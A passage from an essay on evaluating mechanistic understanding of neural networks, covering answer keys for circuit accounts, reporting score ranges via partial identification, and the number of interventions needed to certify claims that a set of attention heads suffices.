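A tester can deal with part of the problem by specifying the question in advance. She could ask how well someone understands GPT-2 Small's choice of name on prompts of a stated form, at the level of attention heads and with only linear maps allowed, rather than how well they understand the whole model. This answers the argument from purpose, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem no longer applies.

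She still has to justify her choice of maps. One check is to try the maps on untrained networks. If a class of maps matches an algorithm to untrained models as well as to trained ones, the match is little evidence about what training produced. Another check is to test the maps on new names. The most complicated maps that Sutter and colleagues tried fail the comparison with untrained models, while linear maps do much better. Neither check guarantees that linear maps can find the real mechanism.

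Declaring terms doesn't always leave one answer, as the XOR network shows. But the tester can ask only questions that every acceptable account answers the same way, such as what a given ablation will do, which she can check by running it. Testing for the components that all the accounts include is less reliable. If a network has two separate routes to an answer and each is sufficient, the routes may share no components, and the test would miss both. It is better to ask which routes are sufficient, because the correct answer is then "either".

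The tester can also check whether her choice of answer key matters by marking the same answers with several acceptable keys and seeing whether the results agree. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a similar check for machine-learning models used as measuring instruments. She calls a measurement stable if all legitimate versions of the instrument agree about the same object. Two thermometers fail this test if their disagreement depends on the temperature, even if both are accurate on average, because systematic disagreement suggests that they measure different things.

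### Reporting a range

If the keys disagree, she can report the whole range of scores. Economists use this approach, called partial identification, when their data and assumptions narrow a quantity down without fixing its value. In lecture slides, Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, apply it to concepts that nobody can observe directly. A researcher starts with a menu of candidate measures and drops those that conflict with what she expects of the concept, such as a strong correlation with a related quantity. For the remaining set M*, she reports

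[lowest β(m), highest β(m)] for m in M*

where β(m) is the result she cares about, calculated with measure m.

In the present case, each m could be an answer key based on a different account of the network. Here are invented scores for three researchers:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 70 | 74 | 78 | 70 to 78 |
| Researcher B | 50 | 55 | 61 | 50 to 61 |
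| Researcher C | 60 | 75 | 81 | 60 to 81 |

A beats B by 17 to 20 points on every key, so A ranks above B even though neither has a definite score. The ranges of B and C overlap slightly, so the ranges alone don't show which ranks higher, but C beats B on every key, by 10 to 20 points. Only the ranking of A and C is undetermined, because A leads by 10 points on the first key and trails by 1 and 3 on the others.

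The usefulness of the range depends on how well the menu is chosen. If the tester allowed unlimited maps, she could add keys until the range ran from 0 to 100. Dell and Rambachan therefore ask researchers to justify both the menu and the expectations that narrow it. They also point out that sampling error makes each result less precise and can change which measures stay on the menu, and that both effects alter the range.

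### Claims that do not need a unique mechanism

Some statements about a mechanism are true or false regardless of how many mechanisms there are. "Some set of three heads is enough to carry the answer" is true if one such set exists, and more sets only make it easier to confirm. He and colleagues worked out how many interventions researchers need to certify claims of this kind, meaning to assert them with a fixed limit on the chance of error. On average, a procedure that is sure to certify a true claim needs at least

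ln(1/α) / D

interventions. Here α is the highest acceptable probability of certifying a false claim, and D is the average evidence that one intervention provides against the closest possibility on which the claim is false.

With α at 0.05, a test of the claim that a particular set of heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time needs at least about 180 interventions if the true rate is 95 per cent, where D is 0.0167. If the true rate is 91 per cent, D falls to 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200, nearly thirty times as many interventions for a gap one-fifth as large. If the true rate is exactly 90 per cent, D is zero and no number of interventions is enough.

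He and colleagues tried this on seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough, along with the number of interventions they expected each claim to need. They certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes much more testing, because researchers have to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The team found the exact size of the smallest circuit in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capital cities, the smallest circuit had exactly two heads in one model and exactly three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

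The usual practice of measuring candidate circuits' success rates on a batch of prompts is less reliable. In the team's experiments with six GPT-2 models, this method accepted claims that were wrong by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

These certificates are narrow in scope. Like the three name movers in Asiaee's experiment, the patched heads may only pass on what earlier heads have computed. Each certificate also depends on the choice of threshold, prompts and type of component. But once researchers have made these choices, there is a fact about whether some set of three heads is enough.

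### No fact of the matter, or hard to find out

A problem can seem to have no determinate answer when researchers merely lack the evidence to find it. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four SAE designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. A correct answer existed in this case, but researchers would have had little indication from the reconstruction score that the SAEs had missed most of it.

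Limited access can have the same effect. In one type of small network that He and colleagues analysed, recordings of the visible units depend on two hidden units only through the product of their fidelities, which measure how consistently each unit does its job. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 would produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, because both products are 0.32. No amount of recording could tell these cases apart, but each hidden unit has a definite fidelity, and setting one of these units by hand once would separate the cases.

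Researchers who can intervene on every neuron do not face this limit. If two accounts of a network still imply the same result for every possible intervention, there is no hidden fact that could make only one of them correct. This may be true of the neuron that adds its inputs. Once we know that its activation is 0, 1 or 2 and how the later neurons respond to each value, it is hard to see what else could make it "really" an OR gate.

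It is unclear how many of the 45,543 readings are like this. To pass, a circuit had to give the right answers on its own, and its gates had to be consistent from layer to layer. Méloux and colleagues did not check each reading against every intervention on the full network, and some would probably fail that check.

Where the accounts do agree on everything, the tester can accept any of them. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but make identical predictions. An examiner would not fail a student for using one instead of the other. An examiner of mechanistic understanding could likewise accept different accounts of a network's gates, provided she decided before the test which kinds of account and which maps she would accept. If she decided afterwards, a candidate who had named the wrong algorithm could always construct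 a map φ under which it was right.
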